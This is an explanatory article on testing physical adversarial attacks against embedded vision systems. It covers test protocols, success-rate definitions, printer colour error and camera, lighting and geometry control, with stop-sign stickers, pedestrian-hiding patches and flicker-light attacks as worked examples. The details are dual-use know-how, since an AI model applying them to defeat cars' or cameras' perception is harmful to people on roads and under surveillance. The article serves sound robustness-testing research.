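# Physical testing of adversarial attacks on embedded vision: capture, repeated trials and reporting

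## What a physical test has to show

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered to make a machine-learning model give a wrong output. In computer vision the input is an image, and the alteration can be too faint for a person to notice. Wei, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Physical Adversarial Attack meets Computer Vision*, trace the discovery to work by Szegedy and colleagues in 2014 on deep neural networks, the type of model behind most modern image recognition. If *f* is the model and *x* an image that it classifies correctly, the attacker looks for a small change *δ* such that *f*(*x* + *δ*) ≠ *f*(*x*). An untargeted attack succeeds if the model gives any wrong answer, while a targeted attack is harder because it needs a specific wrong answer, such as classifying a stop sign as a speed limit sign.

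In most research on these attacks, the attacker changes the pixel values of an image file and passes the file to the model. Guesmi, Hanif and colleagues (2023), in *Physical Adversarial Attacks For Camera-based Smart Systems*, consider it more realistic to assume that the attacker controls only objects outside the machine and has no access to its sensors or internal data. Such an attacker has to put something in front of the camera, often an adversarial patch, which is a printed or displayed pattern optimised to make a vision model fail. A patch covers only a small part of the scene, but its colours can be as strong as the attacker likes. They have to be fairly strong, because a change too faint for the camera to register has no effect.

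The result also depends on how much the attacker knows about the model. In a white-box attack, the attacker computes the pattern using the model's architecture and parameters. In a black-box attack, the attacker sees only the model's outputs, or builds the pattern on a different model and hopes that it carries over. Patterns often carry over badly. In *Robust Physical Adversarial Patches Using Dynamically Optimized Clusters*, Bagley, Meakin and colleagues (2025) made a patch against YOLOv2, a model that finds people in images, and pasted it digitally into test photographs. YOLOv2's average precision, a score for finding the people correctly, fell from 100 to 22, but the larger YOLOv5x still scored 78 with the same patch. The team also tested physical patches on models they weren't made for, and judged the results too poor to report. A test result therefore applies only to the model tested,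 and the write-up should state exactly what the attacker knew. The label "grey-box" is too ambiguous for this, because Wei and colleagues use it for an attacker who knows the model's structure but not its parameters, while Guesmi and colleagues use it for a pattern carried over from another model.

Embedded perception is vision software that runs on the limited computer inside a robot, vehicle or camera and takes its input from that machine's own sensor. Five links connect the attacker's design to the machine's behaviour.

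- **Fabrication.** A printer cannot reproduce every colour in the design.
- **Light.** Sun, shade and lamps change the colours again.
- **Optics.** The lens, the sensor and the viewing distance decide how many pixels the patch fills and how far its neighbouring colours blend.
- **Device pipeline.** The machine processes and resizes the image, runs the model, applies thresholds and tracks objects from frame to frame.
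- **Decision.** Other software turns the result into braking, steering or an alarm.

A pattern can lose its effect at any of these links, and a test is evidence only about the links it included.

### The two-stage test of 2017

By 2017 researchers had only limited and partly contradictory evidence that attacks could still work when the model's input came from a camera. Kurakin and colleagues printed altered images and photographed them with a smartphone, and a model still misclassified the photographs. Sharif and colleagues deceived face recognition with patterned spectacle frames, though with little change in pose, distance or light. Lu and colleagues tried altered road signs on object detectors, which must find a sign in the scene as well as name it, and concluded that the attack did not work.

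Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, found no standard method for evaluating physical attacks and proposed one. They used a laboratory test followed by a field test, as in the physical sciences, and chose distance and angle as the main variables because these change fastest as a car approaches a sign.

In the stationary test the experimenter photographs a clean sign and an altered sign from the same set of positions, with the camera at a roughly constant height. Eykholt and colleagues used 15 positions. Five were at 5 feet, at angles from 0° to 60°. The grid thinned out with distance, and at 25, 30 and 40 feet the camera faced the sign head-on. They then computed the attack success rate:

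$$
\frac{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\{f(A(c^{d,g})) = y^* \;\wedge\; f(c^{d,g}) = y\}}{\sum_{c \in C} \mathbb{1}\{f(c^{d,g}) = y\}}
$$

Here *c* is a photograph of the clean sign from distance *d* and angle *g*, *A*(*c*) is the matching photograph of the altered sign, *y* is the true label and *y*\* is the attacker's target label. The symbol 𝟙 is 1 when the condition in braces holds and 0 otherwise. The denominator is the number of positions at which the model classified the clean sign correctly, and the numerator is the number of those at which it gave the altered sign the target label. Suppose a model classifies the clean sign correctly at 12 of 15 positions and gives the altered sign the target label at 9 of those 12. The rate is 9/12, or 75%, regardless of the results at the other three positions.

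This clean check keeps errors the model would have made anyway from being attributed to the attack. Wei and colleagues build the same restriction into their definition of attack success rate. The check leaves one other possible explanation, that any sticker of that size would have caused the same errors, and ruling that out requires control objects.

The second stage is a drive-by test. The team mounted a smartphone on a car, began recording about 250 feet from the sign and drove straight towards it at 0 to 20 mph until they had passed it. They classified every tenth frame because they reasoned that a vehicle's computer would not have time to process them all. Classifying every fifteenth frame instead made no significant difference.

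The researchers built both target classifiers themselves. LISA-CNN was a small network trained on the 17 most common signs in a US dataset, and it had 91% accuracy on its test images. GTSRB-CNN was trained on German signs, with US stop signs in place of the German ones, and reached 95.7%. The counts below come from the paper's position-by-position results.

| Test object | Classifier | Stationary: attacker's label | Stationary: any wrong label | Drive-by success |
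|---|---|---|---|---|
| Printed stop sign, subtle changes | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 100% of frames |
| Real stop sign, abstract-art stickers | LISA-CNN | 15 of 15 | 15 of 15 | 84.8% of frames |
| Real stop sign, graffiti-style stickers | LISA-CNN | 10 of 15 | 11 of 15 | none reported |
| Printed right-turn sign, altered arrow | LISA-CNN | 11 of 15 | 15 of 15 | none reported |
| Real stop sign, abstract-art stickers | GTSRB-CNN | 12 of 15 | 13 of 15 | 87.5% of frames |

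The paper's best-known results are for abstract-art stickers tested on LISA-CNN, with success rates of 100% in the stationary test and 84.8% in the drive-by test. The right-turn sign result is more instructive because the same 15 photographs give a success rate of 73% if only the attacker's label counts and 100% if any wrong label does. The second figure is arguably the relevant one for safety, so testers have to define failure before anyone looks at the results.

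The perfect stationary score also includes some narrow successes. At 5 feet and 45°, LISA-CNN gave "Speed Limit 45" a confidence of 0.37 and "Stop" 0.31. At four of the 15 positions, the top label's confidence was below 0.5, so a system that ignored labels below that threshold would have discarded it.

The paper acknowledges most of what its design left uncontrolled. The experimenters did not control the light, which ranged from indoor to outdoor. They cropped the sign out of each image by hand to match the images used to design the attack, and this step affected the headline result. When they later cropped the abstract-art images semi-randomly, keeping most of the sign in view, the targeted success rate fell from 100% to 70% on LISA-CNN and from 80% to 60% on GTSRB-CNN. The rates for any wrong label were 90% and 100%, respectively.

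The drive-by evidence comes from only a few runs. The clean baseline for LISA-CNN was two consecutive videos, and the percentages count frames, which are not independent trials. The clean check is also looser here, because two drives at varying speed do not produce frames from identical positions. This did not matter for LISA-CNN, which classified every clean frame correctly, but it would matter for a system that sometimes misses a clean sign. The tests did not use a vehicle computer. A phone recorded the video, people cropped it, and a research classifier labelled the crops.

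### Whether a standard exists now

Surveys from the following years found many more attacks but no agreed way to test them. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2022), in *A Survey on Physical Adversarial Attack in Computer Vision*, collected 69 papers and found no unified evaluation process or criterion. Most experimenters had photographed a still object from a fixed position, and several studies of vehicle camouflage had used small model cars. Wei and colleagues also found no benchmark, and pointed out that fabric and print quality alone make results hard to reproduce. A year later Guesmi and colleagues, who covered 94 attacks, came to the same conclusion. They tabulate seven attacks on scene segmentation and depth estimation, and list all seven as static.

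More recent papers also criticize how attacks are evaluated. Bagley and colleagues write that researchers often evaluate physical attacks "unsystematically" and present isolated successes that hide a patch's limitations. *AdvScene* (2026) calls evaluation limited despite advances in attack design. *SoK* (2026), a review of security in robots that run on large general-purpose AI models, reports that studies commonly use their own testbeds and metrics.

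Standards bodies have published a lot on the robustness of AI, but the most relevant documents do not seem to fill the gap. For GuardAI, an EU-funded project on AI that runs on the device itself, Mavroyiannos, Gurov and colleagues (2026) listed 886 published and draft standards from five international and European committees in *D5.4*. They kept 28 of the published ones and singled out two parts of ISO/IEC 24029 as the most relevant. Part 1 is an overview of existing methods for assessing neural networks. Part 2, as ISO (2023) describes it, covers formal methods, meaning mathematical proofs about how a network responds to a defined set of inputs. These proofs involve no camera or printed object. A draft third part deals with statistical measures of robustness. The 28 also include a report on security testing from the European standards body ETSI, but it concentrates on the machine-learning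 component and leaves out its integration with the rest of the system.

The engineering association IEEE has a standard closer to the subject, *Robustness Testing and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence (AI)-based Image Recognition Service* (2023), which sets out indicators for testing such services against common image corruption and adversarial attacks. Its stated scope is recognition services, not cameras on moving machines. A second IEEE project, *Recommended Practice for Vulnerability Test for Machine Learning Models*, was approved in March 2022 and is still in development.

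The most promising candidate is ISO/IEC 25959, a proposed table for rating how demanding an attack on image recognition is. Evaluators would score the time, expertise, knowledge of the target, opportunity and equipment that the attack requires. According to ISO's proposal, laboratories want this because 2,750 papers from 2022 to 2024 had "adversarial attacks" in the title, far too many to check for every product. For a medium-risk product, such as an automated checkout, evaluators would concentrate on attacks already demonstrated with real objects. For autonomous driving, they would assume a white-box attacker and also adapt promising digital attacks to withstand changes in camera view, placement and lighting. The table would help a laboratory choose which attacks to try but give little guidance on how to run the trial. It is some way from publication, as ISO still lists it as a second working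 draft.

Judging by their published scopes, none of these documents prescribes where to put the camera, how to light the scene or how many runs to make, so a laboratory testing a patch on real hardware still has to write its own protocol.

### What a test can claim

Without a standard, claims have to be worded more precisely. "The attack works" can mean anything from a single misclassified photograph to a car that runs a stop sign. The table lists the main steps between them. Each claim needs its own evidence as well as the evidence for the claims above it.

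| Claim | What the test has to include |
|---|---|
| This image was misread | A capture of the test object, the model's output, and a correct output for the same view without the attack |
| This patch causes misreading over a stated range | One fixed patch, a grid of distances and angles, repeated trials, and control objects |
| This device misreads the scene | The machine's own camera, image processing, model and thresholds, with no cropping by hand |
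| The error lasts long enough to matter | Continuous recording through the machine's tracking or voting, with the error's duration or distance |
| This machine behaves unsafely | A closed loop, in which the machine acts on what it sees, with the unsafe event defined beforehand and matching runs without the attack |

Eykholt and colleagues have solid evidence for the first claim and much of the second, for two classifiers. They also concluded that high success rates in both of their tests make an attack likely to succeed in conditions that cars commonly meet. That seems too strong, because their tests included no detector to find the sign and did not combine labels from successive frames. They expected a real vehicle to take a majority vote over frames, but they reported frame-level rates without applying that vote.

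*Physical Adversarial Attacks on AI Surveillance Systems* (2026) similarly concludes that researchers should study the whole surveillance pipeline instead of the isolated model, and report how long an attack persists. A camera system that tracks a person can tolerate a few missed frames, so a patch that hides its wearer half the time may achieve nothing if the missed frames are scattered, but a lot if they come in one long stretch.

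The graffiti-style stickers show how much can depend on where an attack fails. They fooled LISA-CNN at 10 of 15 positions. Four of the five failures came at 5 feet, and the other at 10 feet and 30° to the side. At all six head-on positions from 40 feet down to 10, LISA-CNN classified the sign as "Speed Limit 45". A car driving straight at the sign would have had the right label only at 5 feet, too late to stop from 20 mph. The 10-in-15 average therefore understates the danger for that approach and overstates it for a camera that only sees the sign from close by.

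Even a lasting error may not cause unsafe behaviour. A car might still stop because its map records a junction, or because the car ahead has stopped. Only a closed-loop test can show whether the error leads to unsafe behaviour, and its result is hard to interpret without records from the earlier stages. If the car stops normally, the patch may have printed badly, the camera may have blurred it, or the tracker may have absorbed a real error. These explanations have very different implications for whether the attack would work on another car. *SoK* notes that, even for the robot studies that do include real-world trials, it remains unclear whether the findings hold for other robot bodies, sensors, controllers and surroundings. A claim about unsafe behaviour therefore has to specify the machine and the conditions in which the behaviour was observed.

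## Making and measuring the test object

An optimised patch starts as an image file, a grid of red, green and blue (RGB) values. The test object is that image printed on paper, vinyl or cloth. It differs from the file in colour, size, shape and shine, so a tester who keeps only the file has no record of what was in front of the camera.

### From file to object

The first change is colour conversion. Most printers mix cyan, magenta, yellow and black ink, so software has to convert each RGB value into amounts of these four inks. *Implementation Note 2* (Luxen, 2026) explains why the simple textbook formula fails on real printers. Overlapping inks do not absorb light independently, and many ink mixtures give the same colour, so the mixture used depends on settings such as the limit on total ink. Every printer also has a limited gamut, the range of colours it can produce. The software replaces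 a colour outside the gamut with one inside it, and a setting called the rendering intent determines which one. The same file can therefore produce different patches on the same printer if the settings differ.

Printing then adds more errors. Ink dots spread on the paper by an amount that depends on the press, the paper and the dot pattern. Purnekar, Tondi and colleagues (2025), in *Print and Scan Simulation for Adversarial Attacks on Printed Images*, also list colour shifts and slight geometric distortion. They attacked a classifier that identifies which printer produced a document, and such a classifier can only work because these errors differ between printers.

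The substrate (the material under the ink) sets the brightest white, and its surface affects the darkest black. Dry Creek Photo, a company that profiles printers, explains that matte paper reflects some light towards the viewer at every angle, which makes black look lighter. Glossy paper gives deeper blacks but reflects lamps and the sun, so glare can hide part of the pattern at some angles. Changing the camera angle during a test therefore changes the glare. The standard for proof prints (ISO, 2016) sets separate requirements for the substrate's colour and gloss, the printed colours and the gamut.

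Cutting can leave a white margin that was not in the design. Mounting can bend, stretch or tilt the sheet, or trap air under it. These errors can be large. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) reassembled a printed frame of position markers incorrectly, and its width-to-height ratio came out at 0.55 instead of 1.00. They also found that their software had been reporting a decal size from a configuration file, not from the patch itself. Measuring the finished object with a ruler is an easy way to check for both kinds of mistake. A patch can also change between the first and last day of a test, as sunlight fades the ink, handling scratches it and edges peel.

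### The non-printability score

Attack designers usually allow for the printer with a non-printability score (NPS), which penalises colours that it cannot reproduce. Sharif, Bhagavatula and colleagues introduced it in *Accessorize to a Crime* (2016), the study of patterned spectacle frames. For one pixel of the patch, the score is

$$
\mathrm{NPS}(\hat{p}) = \prod_{p \in P} |\hat{p} - p|
$$

where *p̂* is the pixel's colour, *P* is a set of printable colours and |*p̂* − *p*| is the distance between two colours in RGB. If *p̂* matches any colour in *P*, one factor is zero and so is the whole product. The score for the patch is the sum over its pixels.

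Later papers changed the formula. In the supplement to their road-sign paper, Eykholt and colleagues count each distinct colour once, so a colour that fills half the patch counts no more than one that fills a single pixel. Wei and colleagues give a version that uses only the squared distance to the nearest printable colour. The values are not comparable across versions, or even across palettes. A colour at a distance of 0.5 from every member of a 10-colour palette has a product of about 0.001, but with 30 colours at the same distance the product is about 0.000000001, even though the colour is no more printable.

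The choice of palette matters more than the formula. Sharif and colleagues printed a chart on their own printer, photographed it and reduced the more than 10,000 colours in the photograph to 30. They also mapped each requested colour to the colour that came out, and used the map to correct the colours they sent to the printer. According to Shrestha and colleagues, who trace the practice to Sharif and colleagues' 2016 paper, researchers now typically compute the score from a generic set of colours. But the 2016 paper's description of its method shows that the practice began later. A low score against a generic palette is weak evidence that a patch will print well, because the palette doesn't describe any particular printer.

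Even when the score uses the right palette and shows that the printer can produce a colour, the printed colour may be wrong. In *Dynamic Adversarial Attacks on Autonomous Driving Systems* (2023), printed patches were meant to make a detector report a stop sign, but the detector's confidence never rose above the 0.5 threshold. The paper attributes this to the narrower range of colours that the score allowed. Colour errors in the printing could have had the same effect, and only measurements of the print would distinguish between the two explanations.

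### Measuring the printer at hand

Shrestha and colleagues, who were designing vehicle-roof decals to be seen by a drone from almost overhead, measured their printer's colour output directly. They printed a chart of 216 requested colours on the printer and material they planned to use, then scanned it. Four corner markers let them correct any tilt or stretch in the scan, so that each printed square lined up with the colour they had requested. They then measured the colour of each square.

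They expressed the errors in CIEDE2000, a standard formula for the difference between two colours. It builds on CIELAB, which describes a colour by its lightness (*L*\*), its position between green and red (*a*\*) and its position between blue and yellow (*b*\*). The simplest measure of colour difference is the straight-line distance between two points in this space. CIEDE2000 adjusts that distance to match human vision better, and its result is written ΔE₀₀. Chroma, the strength of a colour, is its distance from neutral grey:

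$$
C^* = \sqrt{(a^*)^2 + (b^*)^2}
$$

The median error was 14.4, and 5% of the colours were off by more than 24.9. Mean chroma fell from 60.1 to 32.7, so the printed colours were about 46% weaker than the requested ones. Dental research offers a comparison, because fillings have to match teeth. *Harmonizing color measurements in dentistry using translucent tooth-colored materials* uses 0.8 as the difference that half of observers can see. *Perceptibility and Acceptability Thresholds for Color Differences in Ceramic Shade Tabs* puts it at about 2.3. The median error is far above both thresholds, but they apply to people, and a vision model may respond to quite different changes.

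A working printer could produce errors this large, because the chart deliberately included colours that no ink could produce. ChromaChecker's *Realistic ∆E values* (2022) gives 2.0 to 2.5 as the 95th-percentile error of a typical proofing system, roughly a tenth of 24.9, but such a system normally aims for colours it can print. A tester can distinguish printer faults from the effect of unprintable colours by reporting the error for printable colours separately. The 14.4 also includes any scanner error and comes from one chart, made on a printer that the paper doesn't name.

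A scan also leaves out the effects of the lighting and camera used in the test. For an attack on a robot's control model, *TRAP* (2026) captured a printed colour board under real-world conditions, which combines the effects of printer, lighting and camera in one measurement. It makes sense to do both, since a scan is better for checking whether two copies match and a photograph is better for estimating which colours reach the model.

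### What the measured colours changed

To test whether the palette affects an attack, Shrestha and colleagues optimised two patches with the same 17 settings. One patch could use colours from a uniform RGB cube, the usual default, and the other could use only colours from the measured chart. The median distance from a patch's colours to the nearest colour the printer could make was 8.0 for the cube patch and 0.0 for the measured patch.

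They pasted both patches into 2,534 simulated aerial views and tested them on 11 models. The score was net attack success, the attack success rate minus the failure rate with an unoptimised design of the same size. In a single run, the measured palette did better on all six standard segmentation models, which label every pixel of an image. The cube did better on all four detectors and on CLIPSeg, a segmentation model that takes its target as a text prompt.

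The team then repeated the optimisation with two more random seeds, giving three runs per palette. The table shows the measured patch's mean success minus the cube patch's. An ordering counts as resolved if all three runs with one palette had higher success than all three with the other.

| Model | Ahead in the single run | Mean difference over three seeds | Resolved? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepLabv3-R101 | measured | +0.120 | yes |
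| SegFormer-B0 | measured | +0.041 | yes |
| SegFormer-B2 | measured | +0.005 | yes |
| FCN-R50 | measured | +0.025 | no |
| UPerNet-ConvNeXt-T | measured | +0.010 | no |
| UPerNet-Swin-T | measured | −0.003 | no, sign reversed |
| CLIPSeg, "a car" | cube | −0.120 | yes |
| CLIPSeg, "a parked car" | cube | −0.122 | yes |
| YOLOv8n (detector) | cube | −0.018 | yes |
| FCOS (detector) | cube | −0.010 | yes |
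| Faster R-CNN (detector) | cube | −0.007 | no, margin of 0.0004 |
| RetinaNet (detector) | cube | −0.002 | no |

Five of the 12 orderings from the single run were therefore unreliable. Even with three seeds, if the palette made no difference, all three runs with one palette would beat all three with the other about one time in ten, so one of the 12 rows might look resolved by chance. The large differences on DeepLabv3-R101 and CLIPSeg are less likely to be due to chance, although the DeepLabv3-R101 result covers only the 27% of vehicles it found in the clean images.

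Shrestha and colleagues tested 11 more patches against SegFormer-B0 and found that the weakness of printable colours does not explain why they help against some models. Raising the chroma of the measured palette to the cube's level hardly changed the success rate. Three random palettes with the same number of colours and very similar lightness and chroma, but different hues, gave rates of 0.035, 0.113 and 0.136. That spread is three times the variation between seeds, although each palette had only one run. A generic palette therefore can't replace the measured one, even if it is equally dull, and there is no simple rule for correcting the result afterwards.

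All these rates come from composited images. The team printed only the measured-palette patch for a small trial on model vehicles, so they did not physically compare the two palettes.

### Why a count of changed pixels says little

In *Towards an End-to-End (E2E) Adversarial Learning and Application in the Physical World*, Biton, Shams and colleagues (2025) compared digital patches with printed copies. They printed the patches on 300 g/m² paper with a professional Xerox Versant 280, which costs about $35,000. Across three patches and three cameras, an average of 99.34% of pixels differed between the digital and printed versions.

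The count gives a pixel that is off by one brightness level out of 255 the same weight as one that is off by 200, so a very high count doesn't necessarily mean that the printing failed. Making a whole image one level brighter would change nearly every pixel without anyone noticing. In the paper's second experiment, which involved no printer, the team photographed an unchanged scene every 30 seconds under constant laboratory conditions, and 78.26% of pixels differed from one picture to the next.

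Measures of how much the pixels differ are more useful. The largest difference at any single pixel averaged 221 between file and print, against 75 between repeated photographs. That suggests a real printing effect, although a slight misalignment at one sharp edge could produce the same result. The team also reports the *L*₂ distance, the square root of the summed squared differences, at 14,218 and 8,264 respectively. This distance grows with the number of pixels, so the two figures are comparable only if the images are the same size. A mean error per pixel, with its spread, is easier to interpret. Sharif and colleagues reported a mean of 22.9 for patterns they had printed and scanned, with a standard deviation of 38.22. Their near-invisible changes to a whole face averaged 1.7, so the printing error would have obscured them.

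The printed patch's effect on the model matters most. Biton and colleagues found that YOLOv3's average confidence in the target objects was 0.96 without a patch, 0.55 with a digital patch and 0.88 with the printed one. For Faster R-CNN, the figures were 0.98, 0.77 and 0.93. The patch lost most of its effect between the file and the model, but this comparison can't separate the loss due to ink from the loss due to the camera or the light.

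### Choosing a medium

The best medium is the one the claim is about, since each has its own side effects.

| Medium | What it holds constant | What it adds |
|---|---|---|
| Paper on a rigid board | Flat shape and fixed pattern | Fading, damp, and glare if glossy |
| Adhesive vinyl | Position on a sign or vehicle panel | Bubbles, stretching over curves, glare |
| Fabric | The printed design, but not its shape | Folds, stretch and weave, which change as the wearer moves |
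| Projection | The object, which nobody has to touch between conditions | Extra light, and dependence on the surface and the room |
| Screen | The displayed file, with instant switching to a control | Emitted light, reflections, refresh bands and colour shifts with angle |

A screen is a poor substitute for a print because it emits light. A printed patch darkens in the shade along with the sign around it, while a screen stays at its set brightness. The screen may also change the camera's automatic exposure, which changes how the whole scene looks. An attack's success on a screen is good evidence that it works on screens, but the printed version still needs to be tested separately.

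Projection has a similar problem, because a patch's effect varies with the object's colour and the projector's brightness. Biton and colleagues optimised patches in a loop, projecting each new version onto the real object and capturing the result with a camera. The detector's confidence fell by 100% on white, light grey and yellow cups, but by only 45% on a blue cup. In a separate test on a model car, the median reduction was 7% with an 1,800-lumen projector and 30% with a 6,000-lumen one. The projector's light may also have spilled beyond the patch, in which case a fair control would need the same amount of light.

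The team found no statistically significant differences between results at 100, 200 and 400 lux, but it optimised a new patch for each combination of conditions. The result therefore shows that an attacker can adapt a projection to a room. The team's conclusion that projected patches are robust to ambient light is too strong, because the result does not show that a fixed pattern survives a change of lighting, and all three light levels are indoor ones, far below daylight.

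### What to record for each copy

Each copy needs its own identifier and a short record:

- the exact file, its pixel dimensions and the intended printed size;
- the printer, ink, software, colour profile, rendering intent and print date;
- the substrate, its finish and any coating or laminate;
- the measured width, height and margins after cutting;
- the colours of a small test strip printed beside the patch, as ΔE₀₀ from the requested colours and from the other copies;
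- the mounting method, with any curve, crease, gap or bubble;
- a scan or photograph before the first trial and after the last, with the hours of outdoor exposure between them.

For a screen or projector, the report lists the measured brightness, display settings and refresh rate instead of the ink and paper. For a projection, it also needs to include the surface colour and the room light.

A test needs more than one printed copy of a patch, however carefully that copy is measured. Suppose three copies cause failures in 90%, 80% and 20% of trials, and the third does worse because its magenta printed weakly. A team that printed only the third would report a weak attack, and running 100 trials instead of 10 would only make the team more confident in the wrong answer. Published work gives little idea of how large such differences usually are. Shrestha and colleagues measured one chart, and Biton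 and colleagues compared three different patches rather than copies of the same patch.

Three copies are probably a sensible minimum. They are enough to expose a bad misprint, but too few to estimate precisely how much copies vary. They should come from separate print sessions, because copies from the same session share the same ink levels and settings. The tester should also alternate the copies during the trials. If copy A gets all the morning runs and copy B all the afternoon runs, a difference between them could just as well come from the change in sunlight.

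## Controlling the camera, the light and the geometry

A carefully printed patch can still look quite different from one capture (one recording of the scene) to the next, because its appearance depends on the camera's settings, the light, and the positions of the camera and the patch. If several of these change at once, the tester can't tell which one made an attack fail. The table gives a way to set and record each one.

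| Variable | How to set it | What to measure and record |
|---|---|---|
| Distance | Mark positions on the ground, some of them close together | Metres from the lens to the centre of the patch, by tape or laser |
| Angle | Turn the patch on a marked turntable, or move the camera along an arc | Sideways and vertical angles from the line of sight, and any rotation of the patch in its own plane |
| Height | Mount the camera as high as it sits on the real machine | Heights of the lens and the patch's centre |
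| Focus | Use manual focus, or the device's own fixed focus | Focus setting, aperture, and a capture of a fine printed chart at each distance |
| Exposure time | Keep every part of the patch between pure black and pure white | The value for each frame, and the share of patch pixels at either limit |
| Gain (amplification of the sensor's signal) | Keep it as low as the light allows, because it also amplifies noise | The value for each frame |
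| White balance (colour correction for the light) | Set it from a grey card | The red and blue gains, and a capture of the card |
| Shutter type | Use the deployed camera | Global or rolling, and the readout time if rolling |
| Lamp flicker | Use steady lamps, or an exposure that covers whole flicker cycles | A short video of a plain white board at the test exposure |
| Illuminance (light reaching a surface) | Fix the lamps, or choose the time of day | Lux at the face of the patch, before and after each series |
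| Colour temperature | Use one type of lamp and let it warm up | Kelvin, and the lamp's make and model |
| Background | Start with a plain, matt one | A capture of the scene without the test object |

### How many pixels the patch fills

Distance matters mainly because it determines the size of the patch in the image. For a flat patch facing the camera,

$$
s = \frac{f \times S}{Z}
$$

where *s* is the width of the image in pixels, *S* is the real width of the patch, *Z* is its distance from the lens and *f* is the focal length in pixels. To get *f*, divide the lens's focal length by the width of one sensor pixel. A 4 mm lens on a sensor with 0.004 mm pixels has a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A tester without these figures can photograph a 1 m rule from 10 m. If it spans 100 pixels, *f* is 100 × 10 / 1 = 1,000.

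With that camera, a 0.3 m patch spans 1,000 × 0.3 / 20 = 15 pixels at 20 m and 60 pixels at 5 m. If the design is 300 pixels wide, each camera pixel at 20 m blends a block of 20 by 20 design pixels, and any finer detail disappears. If the device then halves the image's width and height before running the model, the patch spans only 7.5 pixels.

Claims that a patch is robust to distance depend heavily on the range tested. In *Transferable Physical-World Adversarial Patches Against Pedestrian Detection Models* (2026), people wore 24 cm printed patches for 20 experiments at each combination of distance and angle, and the attack was stronger at 1 to 1.5 m. In an image from a camera with a focal length of 1,000 pixels, the patch would span 160 to 240 pixels at those distances but only 12 at 20 m. The result is therefore a poor guide to what a car's camera would record.

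The paper defines viewing angle as the angle between the direction the person's body faces and the camera's optical axis, the line straight out through the centre of the lens. This gives the correct angle if the person stands on the axis. But if someone stands 1 m in front of the camera and 1 m to the side, facing back parallel to the axis, the definition gives a viewing angle of 0°, although the camera views the patch from 45°. Measuring from the line between the lens and the patch, instead of from the axis, avoids this error.

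Turning the patch sideways by an angle θ narrows its image by a factor of roughly cos θ. At 60°, the 15-pixel patch is 7.5 pixels wide but still 15 high. Rotating the patch in its own plane, as when a poster hangs crooked, doesn't shrink it but can matter more. In *Breaking the Illusion*, Schack, Petrovic and Saukh tested a patch meant to suppress detections anywhere in the scene. It still worked when tilted by up to 40° about its horizontal or vertical axis, but failed when rotated more than 20° in its own plane.

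When a sign and the lens are at different heights, the vertical viewing angle increases as the camera approaches. If a sign is 1 m higher than the lens, the camera views it from 3° below at 20 m and from 11° below at 5 m.

The accuracy needed also depends on distance. Euro NCAP's *Crash Avoidance Frontal Collisions* (2026), a protocol from the European programme that rates the safety of new cars, requires laboratories to measure positions to 0.03 m and the car's heading to 0.1°. An error of 0.03 m changes the size of the patch's image by a negligible 0.15% at 20 m, but by 6% at 0.5 m.

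### What scale models preserve

If the patch and the distance both shrink by the same factor, *s* stays the same. A 3 cm patch at 2 m spans 15 pixels, as does a 30 cm patch at 20 m. If the rest of the scene and the camera's height shrink by that factor too, the perspective stays the same. A one-tenth model is therefore a cheap way to check whether an attack still works at a given size in the image.

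A one-tenth scale model also changes other conditions of the test, because the camera and the materials stay full size. At 2 m a lens has a shallower zone of sharp focus, so it may blur a background that would be sharp behind a real car. The printer needs dots one-tenth the size to reproduce the same design. Paint stays as glossy, and fabric weave as coarse, as at full size. A 1 cm error in placing the model equals a 10 cm error at full size. The detector may also respond differently to a toy than to the real object.

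Biton and colleagues projected patches onto a model car 33 cm long. The median reduction in YOLOv3's confidence rose from 0.65% at 0.5 m to 15.91% at 1 m and 76.53% at 1.5 m, and they concluded that, within this range, their method works better from further away. But YOLOv3 didn't detect the car beyond 1.5 m even without a patch, so it may already have been close to failing at 1.5 m.

The formula also suggests that this limit comes from the model car. At 1.5 m, the toy looks as long as a 4.5 m car at about 20 m, or 220 pixels with a focal length of 1,000 pixels. A detector should easily find a real car that appears that long. The toy's appearance or the laboratory setting probably made it harder to recognise, so the distance results can't simply be scaled up to a real road.

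### Focus, exposure and light

Poor focus can make a patch seem less effective than it is. *Brightness-Restricted Adversarial Attack Patch* (2023) compared an original patch with two altered copies. Adding the same value to every colour channel hardly affected the success rate, but a mild blur, which mixed each pixel with its immediate neighbours, reduced it significantly. Autofocus is risky because it can focus on the background in one capture and on the patch in the next.

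Too much light can also disable a patch. Schack and colleagues kept the exposure time fixed and varied the room's light from 4 to 61 lux. Darkening the scene made little difference. When the image became so bright that pixels clipped (reached their maximum value), the detector performed as well as it did without a patch. Clipping turns different light colours into the same white, which erases part of the pattern.

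Under a coloured lamp, the patch failed at hues between 200° and 300° on the colour wheel, roughly from blue to magenta. The lamp also changed the brightness of the scene, so hue may not be the only cause. Even so, the result is a reason not to read too much into the earlier finding about colour shifts, because adding one value to every channel is a much simpler change than lighting a room blue.

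Shutter type matters most when the light flickers. A global shutter exposes the whole image at once, while a rolling shutter exposes one row after another. If a lamp's brightness changes during the readout, some rows come out brighter than others. *Invisible Perturbations* (2020) used this effect in an attack, rapidly modulating a light to put patterns into the image. At exposures of 1/750 s and shorter, the classifier gave the attacker's chosen label about 94% of the time. Longer exposures blur the light signal, so a tester who reports only "indoor lighting" leaves out the exposure time, which could determine the result.

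Ordinary lamps can cause weaker bands by accident. A simple lamp on a 50 Hz supply brightens and dims 100 times a second. An exposure of 1/100 s covers a full cycle, so every row gets the same amount of light, but an exposure of 1/1000 s covers only a tenth of the cycle. Flicker from LEDs is harder to predict. According to *An analytic-numerical image flicker study to test novel flicker metrics* (Wittpahl, Deegan and colleagues, 2021), flicker in the image depends on the lamp's frequency, waveform and duty cycle (the share of each cycle for which it is on), as well as on the camera's exposure, readout timing and method of combining exposures. An IEEE standard for automotive cameras (2025) covers flicker, flare, noise and dynamic range. The EMVA 1288 standard, from the machine-vision industry, gives laboratories a common way to compare cameras and sensors.

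Car-safety protocols also offer tested rules for light. Euro NCAP's daylight tests require more than 2,000 lux of even light, with no strong shadows across the test area. The car must not drive towards or away from direct sun. The laboratory records the illuminance before every test if possible, and at least every 30 minutes. For night tests, Euro NCAP's *Testing at low ambient light conditions* (2025) specifies LED street lamps that give an average of 19 ± 3 lux over 11 points along the car's path. With the lamps off, the background must stay below 1 lux. The light meter's error must be under 5%, and the laboratory records its readings before and after each series.

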